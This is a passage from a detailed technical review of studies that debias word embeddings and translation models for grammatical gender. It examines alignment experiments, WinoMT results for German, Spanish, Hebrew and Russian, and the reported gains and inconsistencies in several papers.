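They recommended aligning to a language with grammatical gender, but their own check on Turkish casts doubt on the explanation. Turkish has no grammatical gender and uses one pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", yet aligning English to it reduced the English score to 0.0592, lower than with any of the gendered languages. It also damaged the vectors. In a test that looks up each word's translation among its nearest neighbors in the other language, accuracy was only 53 percent, compared with around 80 percent for the other three targets. Among the four main languages, German aligned to Spanish had the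 lowest accuracy, at 69.8 percent, and also German's lowest bias score. Shrinking all the distances in a space can by itself lower its inBias score. But poor alignment cannot fully explain the lower scores, because Spanish aligned to French reached 87 percent accuracy and its score still fell by a fifth.

Bias also increased for the words that matter most in translation, although the averages don't show it. Zhao and colleagues divided the English occupations into strongly gendered ones, such as "waiter" and "waitress", and weakly gendered ones, such as "doctor" and "teacher". Hard debiasing had reduced the bias score of the weakly gendered group to 0.0126. Aligning these debiased vectors to German raised the score to 0.0269, and aligning them to Spanish raised it to 0.0201. Bias in the strongly gendered words fell, so alignment can partly undo the debiasing of words such as "doctor" while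 the overall score barely changes or even falls.

### Predicting occupations across languages

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect a program that uses the vectors. They collected short biographies from the web, removed names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr.", and trained a neural network to predict each person's occupation. They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between men and women, averaged over occupations.

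With German vectors and German biographies, the gap was 10.4 percentage points. Aligning the vectors to English raised it to 15.4 points, while aligning them to Spanish lowered it to 9.5 and aligning them to debiased English lowered it to 6.5. The Spanish space had scored better for German than debiased English on InBias, so InBias was again a poor guide to behavior. The smaller gap with debiased English also came with lower accuracy for women, whose average fell from 59.9 to 55.3 percent, while men's stayed at 53.6 percent.

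For the transfer test, they trained the network on English biographies and fine-tuned it on a smaller set in another language, after balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation. The table shows the remaining gap in percentage points, depending on the space to which both languages were aligned:

| Transfer from English to | English space | Debiased English | Spanish space | German space | French space |
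|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.7 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| Spanish | 8.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| French | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Debiased English reduced the gap by 16 percent for German, 26 percent for Spanish and 32 percent for French. This is the only result in the study that fits the idea that debiasing transfers less well to a three-gender language. The evidence is thin because the study had only 12,976 German biographies, of which about 2,900 were of women, compared with 82,863 Spanish ones. Accuracy also fell most for German, from 39.4 to 33.5 percent. For transfer from German to English, the gap stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 points in every space.

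Multilingual BERT, a single language model trained on many languages, needs no alignment. Zhao and colleagues used it in place of the word vectors, without balancing the data. Accuracy in the transfer from English to German doubled to 76 percent, and the gap fell from 16.5 to 7.5 points. Accuracy also improved for Spanish, but the gap rose from 2.8 to 5.5 points. Zhao and colleagues suggested Czech and Slovak for future work.

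### Carrying an English correction into other languages

Lauscher and colleagues tested more three-gender languages (German, Russian and Croatian), along with Spanish, Italian and Turkish. They learned a correction from English word lists, rotated the vectors of all six languages into the English space and applied the correction there. They measured bias with WEAT, using science and art words as targets and male and female words as attributes.

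Two of their methods work as follows:

- GBDD (generalized bias-direction debiasing) subtracts every art word from every science word, finds the main direction of these differences and removes it from all vectors. The formula is the same as the neutralizing step of hard debiasing without the final rescaling, but here the direction separates science from art rather than men from women.
- BAM (the bias-alignment model) finds the rotation that best maps one group of words onto the other and then averages the original space with the rotated one.

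The clustering columns show how accurately an algorithm can separate the science words from the art words, with 50 percent as chance.

| Language | WEAT before | WEAT after GBDD | WEAT after BAM | Clustering before | Clustering after GBDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.97 | 98.3% | 55.4% |
| Croatian | 0.13 | 0.54 | −0.01 | 98.6% | 59.9% |
| Russian | 0.37 | 0.73 | −0.41 | 62.0% | 62.4% |
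| Spanish | 1.16 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 99.8% | 60.0% |
| Italian | 0.10 | −0.28 | −0.70 | 99.8% | 56.1% |
| Turkish | 1.72 | 1.41 | 1.49 | 99.3% | 64.3% |

Before the correction, only Spanish and Turkish had a statistically significant WEAT effect. The three-gender languages showed no measurable stereotype to remove, so their WEAT scores cannot show whether an English correction would remove one. The word lists were translated from English, and translated lists can mix the effects of grammar with stereotypes, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found for Spanish.

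The scores do show a risk of overcorrection. BAM produced a significant effect in the opposite direction for German, with science closer to the female words. A third method, a neural network called DebiasNet, did the same for Italian. Lauscher and colleagues attribute this to applying a strong correction, learned from biased English vectors, to languages without that bias. The number of genders is an unlikely cause, since it happened in both German, which has three, and Italian, which has two. Lauscher and colleagues attribute the poor results for Turkish to a weaker alignment with English.

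On the clustering test, GBDD worked about as well in German and Croatian as in Spanish and Italian. Russian was already near the level that the others reached after debiasing. GBDD barely changed how well the German, Russian and Croatian vectors agreed with human similarity ratings, whereas DebiasNet reduced that agreement in all three. These results are good evidence that a direction learned in English can be found and removed in a three-gender language, but weaker evidence about gender bias, because the clustering test measures whether words like "physics" and "poetry" can still be told apart, a distinction that a translator needs.

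Debiasing multilingual BERT in one language can also reduce bias in another, though imperfectly. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found this when comparing English, French, German and Dutch, but INLP overcorrected gender bias in French, and retraining on sentences with the genders swapped overcorrected it in German. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) reports that debiasing with data from several languages reduced gender bias more than debiasing with data from one. Neither study tested translation.

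### Shared and language-specific translation models

A multilingual translation model can connect its languages in two main ways. In a shared architecture, all languages use the same encoder, decoder and vocabulary, which lets the model translate between languages that were never paired in training. In a language-specific architecture, each language has its own encoder and decoder, all trained to work together, so an English encoder can pass its output to a German or a Spanish decoder.

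Debiasing is affected by whether languages share an embedding table. In a shared vocabulary, the token "die" may have a single vector for the English verb and the German article, so an edit meant for one language also changes the other. With separate tables, a developer can edit the English encoder's input vectors without changing any German vector.

Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two architectures on WinoMT, without any debiasing. They trained the models on debates of the European Parliament in English, German, Spanish and French, with about 2 million sentence pairs for each pair of languages, and also built bilingual models for comparison. An earlier version of the paper, *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, added models trained with a further million English–Russian sentence pairs.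 The table gives the percentage of people who kept the right gender in translation from English:

| Into | Bilingual | Shared | Language-specific | Shared, with Russian | Language-specific, with Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.1 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 51.7 | 65.5 |
| Spanish | 46.0 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| French | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Russian | 35.5 | – | – | 35.4 | 32.1 |

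The language-specific models did better for every language except Russian, by margins ranging from 0.3 points in French to 13.8 in German. Adding Russian to the training data raised the language-specific German score by nine points and lowered the shared Spanish score by seven, so differences of a few points between the architectures may not mean much. With Russian included, ΔG for German was 28.5 in the shared model and 8.6 in the language-specific one, so the shared model had a much stronger preference for masculine forms.

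German has the highest accuracy in every column and Russian the lowest, although both have three genders. A system that translated everyone as masculine would score about 47 percent, which is higher than the Russian models scored. They had less training data, and WinoMT's difficulty with Russian word forms probably lowered the scores further. Russian vocabulary also contributed to the low scores. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* lists "physician", "lawyer" and "sheriff" among the jobs whose Russian names have no feminine form, and notes that speakers barely use the feminine word for "driver". The models also translated "mechanic" as *mekhanika*, the feminine noun for the field of mechanics.

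### Gender information in the encoder

To explain the difference between the architectures, Costa-jussà and colleagues looked for gender information in the encoder's output. They trained a classifier to predict whether a person in a WinoMT sentence was male, female or neutral from the vector of either the occupation word or the word "the" before it. "The" has no gender of its own, so any gender information in its vector must come from the rest of the sentence, such as a later "she". They trained it on 1,000 sentences and tested it on the other 2,888.

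The language-specific encoder's vectors contained more gender information than the shared encoder's, for both kinds of word. Among the bilingual models, the English encoder trained for German did about 30 percent better on this measure than those trained for Spanish and French, even though German has a third gender. The target language thus affects how a model represents the English sentence. Models with more gender information in their encoder vectors also translated gender more accurately.

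The models also differed in their attention, the weights that determine how much each English word contributes to the next word of the translation. When choosing an article, the shared model gave more weight to "the" and the occupation, although the vectors for these words contained little gender information. The language-specific model gave more weight to the rest of the sentence, which includes the pronoun.

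More gender information was associated with better translation, but this is not evidence against debiasing the embedding table. The classifier used vectors that the encoder had already combined with context, and in those vectors "doctor" should carry the gender of "her" when "her" refers to the doctor.

### Debiased vectors in a many-language model

A brief search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that uses debiased word vectors in a multilingual translation model. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a large language model tuned for translation into languages including Czech, German and Russian, but changed the model's internal weights rather than its word vectors.

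In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) applied hard debiasing to bilingual OPUS-MT models that translate from English into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. They also tested M2M100, which translates directly between any two of 100 languages, but only without debiasing. Its gender accuracy was 70.8 percent for Spanish, 61.7 for French, 47.8 for Ukrainian and 48.5 for Russian. The original bilingual models were within three points of these figures, and hard debiasing changed their accuracy by less than one point in each language.

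The same edit would probably also cover fewer professions in M2M100. Staliūnaitė and colleagues debiased only professions stored as a single token, and a vocabulary for 100 languages probably splits more English job titles into several tokens.

Such an experiment would still be a good test of whether the third gender matters. A researcher could edit the English vectors once and then translate the same sentences into Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Czech with the same model. The edit and the encoder would be identical for all five languages, unlike with separate bilingual models. The amount of training data would differ, so German and Czech would need to be compared with two-gender languages that the model translates about equally well.

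## The first translation test, from English to Spanish

*Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques* (Escudé Font and Costa-jussà, 2019) reported the first attempt to debias a translation system through its word vectors. The researchers trained ten systems to translate from English to Spanish and checked whether each used the right word for "friend", *amigo* for a man or *amiga* for a woman. Two of the systems with debiased vectors almost never made a mistake. A third, with vectors from the same debiasing method, used the masculine form for nearly every woman.

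### Ten versions of one system

All ten systems were Transformers, by then the standard encoder-decoder model in machine translation. They trained on the same 16,554,790 sentence pairs from United Nations documents, European Parliament debates, news and web pages. The baseline system learned its word vectors from scratch. The other nine started with 512-dimensional vectors that Escudé Font and Costa-jussà had already trained on the same text. Each of these nine used one of three kinds of vectors (plain GloVe, GloVe after hard debiasing, or GN-GloVe) in the encoder, the decoder or both.

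Escudé Font and Costa-jussà translated the English lists of gendered words by hand for the Spanish vectors, and changed or dropped pairs that did not work in Spanish. They do not explain how they treated job titles with a masculine and a feminine form, or nouns for things.

Two other details remain unclear. The paper describes putting vectors in the layers that read words, but does not mention the decoder's output table, which directly determines the odds of *amigo* and *amiga*. It also does not say whether the entry that GN-GloVe reserves for gender stayed in the vectors. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) noted in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* that users can delete this entry after training. If Escudé Font and Costa-jussà kept it, the translation system still received the gender information through that entry.

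### Translation quality

On a standard set of 3,000 sentences from news articles, the baseline had a BLEU score of 29.78. The other systems scored as follows:

| Vectors | In the encoder | In the decoder | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GloVe | 30.21 | 30.24 | 30.62 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 30.16 | 30.09 | 29.95 |
| GN-GloVe | 29.12 | 30.13 | 30.74 |

The abstract reports gains of up to one BLEU point. The best system, with GN-GloVe in both the encoder and decoder, scored 0.96 points above the baseline, but plain GloVe in the same positions had already gained 0.84, so debiasing added only 0.12. In the other five comparisons with plain GloVe in the same position, debiasing lowered the score. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà stress that their models do not reduce translation quality, but GN-GloVe in the encoder alone scored 0.66 points below the baseline.

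### "Friend" after "her" and after "Mary"

To test for gender bias, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà made sentences from one template, such as "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk". Other versions replace "her" with "him", "Mary" or "John", and the jobs come from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics list. A reader will assume that the friend is the person just mentioned, so the sentence indicates the friend's gender. The paper reports a test size of about 1,000 sentences, probably for each of the four versions, since a score of 99.9 percent would be impossible if each had only 250.

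The table shows how often each system chose the right form, in percent:

| Vectors | her (*amiga*) | him (*amigo*) | Mary (*amiga*) | John (*amigo*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.8 | 99.9 | 69.5 | 99.9 |
| Plain GloVe, encoder | 2.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Plain GloVe, decoder | 95.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 100.0 |
| Plain GloVe, both | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Hard-debiased, encoder | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
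| Hard-debiased, decoder | 12.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Hard-debiased, both | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| GN-GloVe, encoder | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.7 | 100.0 |
| GN-GloVe, decoder | 97.2 | 100.0 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| GN-GloVe, both | 99.6 | 100.0 | 56.4 | 100.0 |

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report that accuracy improved by 30 percentage points over the baseline. The whole gain comes from the sentences with "Mary", where accuracy rose from 69.5 to 100 percent with hard-debiased vectors on both sides. With "her", the baseline was already right 99.8 percent of the time, so debiasing could improve almost nothing. Plain GloVe on both sides reached 90 percent with "Mary", so debiasing itself added only the last 10 points.

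"Mary" is probably harder than "her" because "I've known her" becomes *La conozco*, which gives the decoder the feminine pronoun *la* as a clue when it reaches "friend". In *Conozco a Mary*, the name is the only clue. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà write that they used Spanish names to reduce ambiguity, but Mary and John are English names. *Mary–John* is also one of the ten pairs from which Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated the gender direction, so "Mary" is not an independent test word for hard debiasing.

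The near-perfect scores for "him" and "John" are weak evidence of good translation, because a system that always wrote *amigo* would get them too. The system with plain GloVe in the encoder nearly did this. Its BLEU score was still higher than the baseline's, so BLEU did not reveal the problem.

### No consistent pattern

The effect of debiasing depended on where the vectors were used, and the best position differed between the two methods. Compared with plain GloVe in the same position, hard debiasing raised accuracy for "Mary" by 99.5 points in the encoder and by 10 points in the encoder and decoder together, but lowered it by 4 points in the decoder alone. GN-GloVe raised accuracy by 7.7 points in the encoder and 47.8 points in the decoder, but lowered it by 33.6 points when used in both. Four of the six debiased systems did worse than the baseline.

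Lost meaning does not seem to explain why hard debiasing failed in the decoder. If the method treated *amiga* as a neutral word, it would have removed part of what distinguishes *amiga* from *amigo*, just as neutralizing *Ärztin* would in German. But the system with hard-debiased vectors on both sides started with the same decoder vectors and got every "Mary" sentence right.

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) offer a possible explanation for the success in the encoder. They trained a network to predict people's occupations from nearly 400,000 English biographies. Hard debiasing made the network more biased. The average gap between men and women in how often it recognized their occupation rose from 0.091 to 0.119. About 95 percent of the words in a biography are gender-neutral, but their embeddings lean slightly toward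 one gender or the other, which partly hides the signal from words such as "she". Neutralizing these words removes that noise and makes the person's gender easier to detect.

A clearer gender signal is harmful when a program predicts occupations, but a translation system needs one to choose *amiga*. This could explain why accuracy for "Mary" rose from 0 to 99.5 percent with hard-debiased vectors in the encoder. However, GN-GloVe is also meant to keep gender out of neutral words, and it reached only 7.7 percent in the encoder. Prost and colleagues reduced the gap in their system to 0.069 by removing the gender direction from every word and giving pairs such as "he" and "she" the same vector. A translation system could not use that method because it could no longer distinguish the two pronouns.

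Chance may account for much of the pattern. The paper gives one result per system and none from repeated training runs, which would have taken a lot of computing time, since each run took three to five days on four graphics processors. Two runs of the same design with different random starting values might score very differently on this test. The neuter did not cause the pattern, so similarly erratic results in German or Russian would not by themselves be evidence that a third gender is the obstacle.

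### One template

Most of the scores for "her" and "Mary" are close to 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that many of the systems made nearly the same choice whatever the job. A translation system normally produces the option with the higher probability. Suppose a system gives *amiga* a probability of 51 percent and *amigo* 49 percent in every sentence. Its accuracy for women is 100 percent, but if a slight change in the vectors reverses the two probabilities, it falls to zero. The 1,000 sentences are therefore much less informative than 1,000 unrelated ones would be.

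A different wording might have given different results. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. Across four language tasks, the change in measured bias ranged from an 81 percent reduction to a 162 percent increase.

The template is also easier than the sentences in WinoMT because it mentions only one person besides the speaker. Stanovsky and colleagues published WinoMT in the same month as the revised version of the Spanish study. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) later adapted WinoMT to Basque, which has no grammatical gender, to study how Basque job words are translated into Spanish and French.

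### The vectors kept changing

The systems started with the debiased vectors but adjusted them during training, along with all their other parameters, using text that still had the usual gender patterns. If "nurse" mostly corresponds to the feminine *enfermera* in that text, changing the vector of "nurse" to make *enfermera* more likely lowers the translation loss. GN-GloVe's own loss includes terms that keep gender in one entry of each vector, but ordinary translation training has no equivalent terms.

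Training could thus have undone some or all of the debiasing. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report no measurements taken after training, so it is unknown how neutral the vectors still were when the systems translated the test sentences. Unless the differences between systems were due to chance, the starting vectors had some lasting influence, but it may not have involved gender.

One way to avoid the problem is to hold the debiased vectors fixed, as Prost and colleagues did. *FineDeb* (2023), a method for debiasing language models, also freezes the debiased part of the model while continuing to train the layer that predicts words. According to the paper, even this training may bring back some bias. Another option is to edit a translation model's vectors after training.

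### The friend's job

The main test does not measure how the job is translated, although stereotypes about jobs were the reason for the study. In the introduction, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà describe a system that translates "friend" as *amiga* when the friend is a nurse and as *amigo* when the friend is a doctor. But they do not break down the results by occupation, so the table does not show whether the baseline's errors with "Mary" were mostly in stereotypically male jobs.

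The paper shows how each system translated two sentences about a woman's job, refrigeration mechanic in one and mine shuttle car operator in the other. Most systems called the mechanic an *amiga* but gave her the masculine job title *mecánico*. Only the system with GN-GloVe on both sides used feminine titles in both sentences, *mecánica* and *operadora*. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report that it was also better with other technical jobs, such as "criminal investigator", but they give no counts. It also had the highest BLEU score, but it did poorly on the study's main measure, choosing *amiga* for "Mary" only 56.4 percent of the time.

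That measure also counts a sentence as correct as long as "friend" is right, even if the rest is wrong. One system with a perfect score for "her" translated "mine shuttle car operator" as *mine de minas*, which is meaningless. Some job titles cannot reveal a gender error because their Spanish translation is the same for men and women, such as *contable* for "accounting clerk".

### From preprint to published paper

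The January 2019 preprint of *Equalizing Gender Biases in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques* presented "the first debiased machine translation system" in its abstract. The June 2019 revision dropped that phrase from the abstract but still described the work as the first study to propose debiasing techniques for machine translation. The version published that August in the workshop volume *Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* has the same wording and figures as the June revision.

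The published paper therefore keeps the preprint's inconsistencies. According to the text, accuracy dropped with "her" in all models, but three of the ten scored 100 percent with both "her" and "him". The system with hard-debiased vectors in the encoder is one of these three, yet in the sample translations it uses the masculine *amigo* for the female refrigeration mechanic.

Later papers describe the results cautiously. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) credits the method with an improvement "on some examples", and *How sensitive are translation systems to extra contexts?* (2022) calls its effectiveness debatable. The second paper relies on general criticism of debiasing, including Gonen and Goldberg's clustering tests, rather than on a repeat of the Spanish experiment.

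*Debiasing Word Embeddings Improves Multimodal Machine Translation* (Hirasawa and Komachi, 2019) has a similar title and appeared the same year, but its "debiasing" is unrelated to gender. The paper covers translation from English into German and French with the help of images, and it corrects vector spaces in which some words are among the nearest neighbors of too many others.

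## Translation tests into German, Hebrew and Russian

In the most detailed experiment on debiased translation into three-gender languages, accuracy on difficult WinoMT sentences rose by about four percentage points in German and three in Hebrew, but hardly at all in Russian. German and Russian have three genders and Hebrew has two, so the number of genders does not explain the pattern. The researchers attribute it to the Russian model splitting more job names into several tokens. This explanation fits the figures better, but there is little evidence for it.

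### Editing finished models

For *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, Bar Iluz and three colleagues used OPUS-MT, a family of freely available translation models, with a separate model for each target language. They edited the word vectors after training, so later training could not undo the edit, as it may have done in the Spanish experiment. They varied three things:

- the method, which was hard debiasing, INLP or LEACE;
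- the embedding table, which was the encoder input, the decoder input or the decoder output;
- the choice of words, which was every token in the vocabulary, every profession on a list, or only the listed professions that have a token to themselves.

They also tried the tables in combination, but this did not change their findings.

To find the gender direction in each target language, the researchers asked a native speaker to translate the ten English pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues and to replace pairs that did not suit the language, such as *Mary–John*. The appendix describes this step for "both" methods, presumably hard debiasing and INLP, and does not explain where the labels for LEACE came from. All ten pairs contrast male with female words, so the calculation left out the neuter. The experiment therefore shows how a two-class edit performs in three-gender languages, but not whether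 a three-class edit would do better.

*Er–sie* is not the only ambiguous pair in German. The obvious translation of *her–his* is *ihr–sein*, but *sein* also means "its" and "to be".

The test consisted of the 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences in WinoMT. In one, a lawyer looks into accusations against a cashier "because she needed to understand the case", so the translation should refer to the lawyer as a woman. The researchers took the professions to debias from WinoBias, which is part of WinoMT, so they tested the models on the same words they had debiased. The results may not carry over to other occupations.

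### Results by language

The table shows the percentage of people whose gender stayed correct in translation. For each language and choice of words, it gives the best result from applying hard debiasing or INLP to any embedding table.

| | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical genders | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| No debiasing | 57.7 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| All listed professions | 60.9 | 48.3 | 41.0 |
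| Single-token professions only | 61.9 | 48.4 | 41.2 |
| Best gain, in points | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The text of the paper puts the German gain at 3.7 points, although the table implies 4.2. An earlier preprint has the same mismatch.

Debiasing every token produced garbled translations, so the researchers left those results out. Debiasing only the professions that are a single token worked slightly better than debiasing all listed professions. The researchers suggest that the pieces of a split word do not carry the same gender information as the whole word.

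Even the best scores are low. A system that translated everyone as masculine would get about 50 percent on these sentences, more than the Hebrew and Russian models achieved with either method.

The gains may also be somewhat inflated. Each figure is the best of six combinations of method and table, and the researchers chose it using the same sentences on which they report it. Picking the highest of six scores produces a small gain even if the differences are due to chance, and the Russian gain is about three sentences.

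According to the paper, all results are statistically significant. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of sentences that only the original model got right with the number that only the debiased model got right. But they pooled the results by method or by embedding table and did not report a test for any individual language. A difference of three sentences would not be significant even if no other sentence had changed.

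### Encoder or decoder

The best place to debias depended on the method. This table gives the accuracy averaged over the three languages, which was 48.1 percent without debiasing:

| Embedding table | Hard debiasing | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | 49.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Decoder input | 48.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Decoder output | 48.0 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

Applying LEACE in the decoder gained 5.7 points, by far the best result. The comparison by language covers only hard debiasing and INLP, so its figure of 0.2 points for Russian does not show that LEACE failed there too. The appendix has no significance test for LEACE alone, but a net gain of roughly 270 sentences across three languages is too large to be due to chance.

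The two tables are slightly inconsistent. The best results for the three languages average 50.5 percent, but INLP at the decoder output averages 50.7 percent. The best results were chosen from settings that include this one, so their average cannot be lower. At least one figure must be wrong or come from a different setting.

McNemar's test detects a change in either direction, so a low p-value in the pooled tests can reflect worse translations. The lowest p-value, about 5 in 10 billion, is for the encoder input, where two of the three methods made the translations worse.

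Linearity does not explain why the methods perform differently, although the researchers suggest that INLP and LEACE work best at the decoder output because they are linear and no non-linear layers follow. They write that hard debiasing has a "non-linear PCA component", but principal component analysis is linear, and so is removing the direction it finds. The only non-linear step in neutralizing a word is rescaling the vector to length 1. LEACE also did equally well at the decoder input, where its edit still has to pass through all the decoder's non-linear layers.

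A simpler possibility is that the methods removed different information. In the decoder, hard debiasing changed the average by only 0.1 points, which suggests that deleting a single direction was too weak an edit to matter there. In the encoder, INLP and LEACE may have deleted information about the job as well as its gender. The experiment does not test either suggestion.

### Only the anti-stereotypical half

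All these scores come from sentences that contradict a stereotype, so a model that always contradicted the stereotype would score 100 percent. A model could improve its score by following the pronoun more often, which is the aim. It could also improve by translating more doctors as women regardless of the pronoun, but it would then do worse on sentences about male doctors. The paper does not report scores for the stereotypical sentences, ΔG or ΔS, so readers cannot tell which of these happened.

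Debiasing could also have had no effect on the stereotypical sentences. In that case, the average gain of 1.5 points from hard debiasing in the encoder would be about 0.75 points over both halves.

### The cost in translation quality

To check translation quality beyond gender, the researchers computed BLEU on 3,003 news sentences for German, 1,997 news sentences for Russian and 1,000 sentences from TED talks for Hebrew. According to their chart and description, hard debiasing and LEACE lowered BLEU slightly. INLP lowered it more clearly, and larger gains in gender accuracy came with larger losses in BLEU, as one would expect from a method that deletes many directions.

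Most sentences in news and talks contain none of the few dozen job names that the edit changes, so these texts are a lenient test of it. A small drop in BLEU mainly shows that the edit did not damage unrelated sentences. It is weak evidence of how well the system translates sentences that mention a lawyer or a nurse.

### Checking the Hebrew translations by hand

The researchers also examined the Hebrew translations from one setting, hard debiasing of single-token professions at the encoder input. They chose it because it changed more translations than the other methods, though it still changed only 184 of the 1,584.

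The edit corrected the person's gender in 32 percent of these 184 changed translations, or about 59 sentences, and made a correct gender wrong in 3 percent, or five or six sentences. The other 65 percent of the changes did not affect whether the gender was right. The net gain is about 53 sentences, a little over 3 percent of the test set.

The automatic scoring had found an improvement in 26 percent of the changed sentences, so it slightly underestimated the benefit. Hebrew spelling may partly explain this. Stanovsky and colleagues note that the masculine and feminine words for "baker" are spelled the same without vowel marks, which Hebrew texts usually omit.

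In about 28 or 42 of the remaining sentences, depending on how one reads the paper's percentages, the edit changed the other person's gender. One English sentence says that a salesperson talked to an auditor "because she was worried about the audit". The pronoun refers to the salesperson, whose gender in the translation stayed the same, but the auditor became a woman. The researchers rightly do not count this as an error, since the English leaves the auditor's gender open. But it shows that the edit can produce feminine forms even when no pronoun indicates the person's gender, so some of the corrected sentences may be due as much to luck as to better use of the context.

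### The single-token explanation

Hard debiasing and INLP improved translation into German more than into Hebrew, even though German has a third gender, and barely improved translation into Russian. As expected from the geometric argument, a two-class edit barely moves neuter nouns in the vector space, but the translation of job names into German still improved.

The researchers point instead to the share of professions that have their own token: 83 percent in German, 65 percent in Hebrew and 59 percent in Russian, which has many case endings. Editing single-token professions affects fewer words in Russian, so it should help less there.

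The gains follow the same order as the shares, but this is weak evidence because two unrelated rankings of three languages would agree one time in six. The differences in gain also don't match the differences in share well. Hebrew's share is only six points above Russian's, yet its gain was 2.6 points larger. German's share is 18 points above Hebrew's, but its gain was only 1.4 points larger.

The paper also does not specify whether the shares refer to English job names or to their translations. Hard debiasing helped only at the encoder input, where the words are English. Russian case endings cannot cause the English word "lawyer" to be split, though a large Russian vocabulary might leave less room for whole English words if the two languages share one vocabulary. If the shares refer to translations, 83 percent is surprisingly high for German, given an earlier study's findings on feminine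 job titles.

The researchers also collected the ten gendered pairs for Spanish but report no Spanish results. Spanish has two genders, so comparing it with German would have shown whether Hebrew is typical of two-gender languages.

### Split words are usually rare words

In the earlier study, *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz (also spelled Iluz), Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) asked native speakers to translate 40 professions into German, Spanish and Hebrew. They kept 67 German, 45 Spanish and 54 Hebrew pairs of masculine and feminine forms. In OPUS-MT, the feminine forms had more tokens than the masculine forms, and only a small portion of them were single tokens. The difference was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine often replaces an ending instead of adding one, as in *consejero* and *consejera* ("adviser").

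If the German vocabulary has a single token for *Arzt* but splits *Ärztin*, an edit to single-token professions changes only the masculine word. Part of the decoder's gain in the later experiment could then come from making masculine forms less likely in general.

How words were split into tokens correlated with the model's bias. For each pair of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical forms, Eluz and colleagues compared the difference in token counts with the difference in how accurately the model used the two forms. The correlation was −0.37 in German and Spanish and −0.41 in Hebrew, so the model tended to use the form with fewer tokens more accurately.

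But split words are usually rare, and a model also has more trouble producing rare words. To separate the two effects, Eluz and colleagues counted the forms in about a million sentence pairs per language from the collection used to train OPUS-MT. German masculine forms were almost ten times as common as feminine ones. Forms that include both genders, such as *Mechaniker\*in*, occurred seven times, compared with 1,351 times for feminine forms.

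After accounting for frequency, they found no significant link between the number of tokens in a word and accuracy in any of the three languages. With so few pairs, the test could have missed a weak link, but the result suggests that words split into several tokens are mostly just rarer. They also cite Libovický and colleagues (2022), who found that Czech and German translation models that process text one character at a time have about as much gender bias as models that use subword tokens.

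The low share of single-token professions in Russian may therefore also reflect how rare these words are in the training data. A debiasing method cannot reach a word that is split into several tokens, but the model may also have had too few examples of the word to learn to use its feminine form, and editing vectors does not add the missing examples.

### Training only the embedding table

Eluz and colleagues also tried changing the vectors by training. They generated sentences of the form "He is the" or "She is the" followed by a profession, with equal numbers of men and women, and paired them with human translations. They then trained the OPUS-MT models on these sentences for about ten minutes, adjusting the embedding layer and freezing everything else. In a second version, they first added every masculine and feminine job title to the vocabulary as a whole token. *Exploring the Impact of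 Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* gives these results for the whole of WinoMT:

| | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 62.2 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 31.4 |
| German, trained | 67.1 | −2.9 | 21.5 | 31.3 |
| German, trained with whole job titles | 67.8 | 1.1 | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Spanish, original | 56.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| Spanish, trained | 58.9 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 42.0 |
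| Spanish, trained with whole job titles | 58.0 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 38.3 |
| Hebrew, original | 52.1 | 12.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
| Hebrew, trained | 54.0 | 7.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Hebrew, trained with whole job titles | 52.4 | 10.4 | 40.7 | 35.1 |

German again gained the most, 4.9 points, compared with 2.6 in Spanish and 1.9 in Hebrew. The German model's bias toward masculine forms disappeared, and its BLEU score fell by only 0.1 points. However, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences grew from 12.5 to 21.5 points. The model had apparently learned to use feminine job titles more often, but mainly for jobs it already associated with women. A rough calculation from the accuracy and ΔS suggests that the anti-stereotypical German sentences hardly improved.

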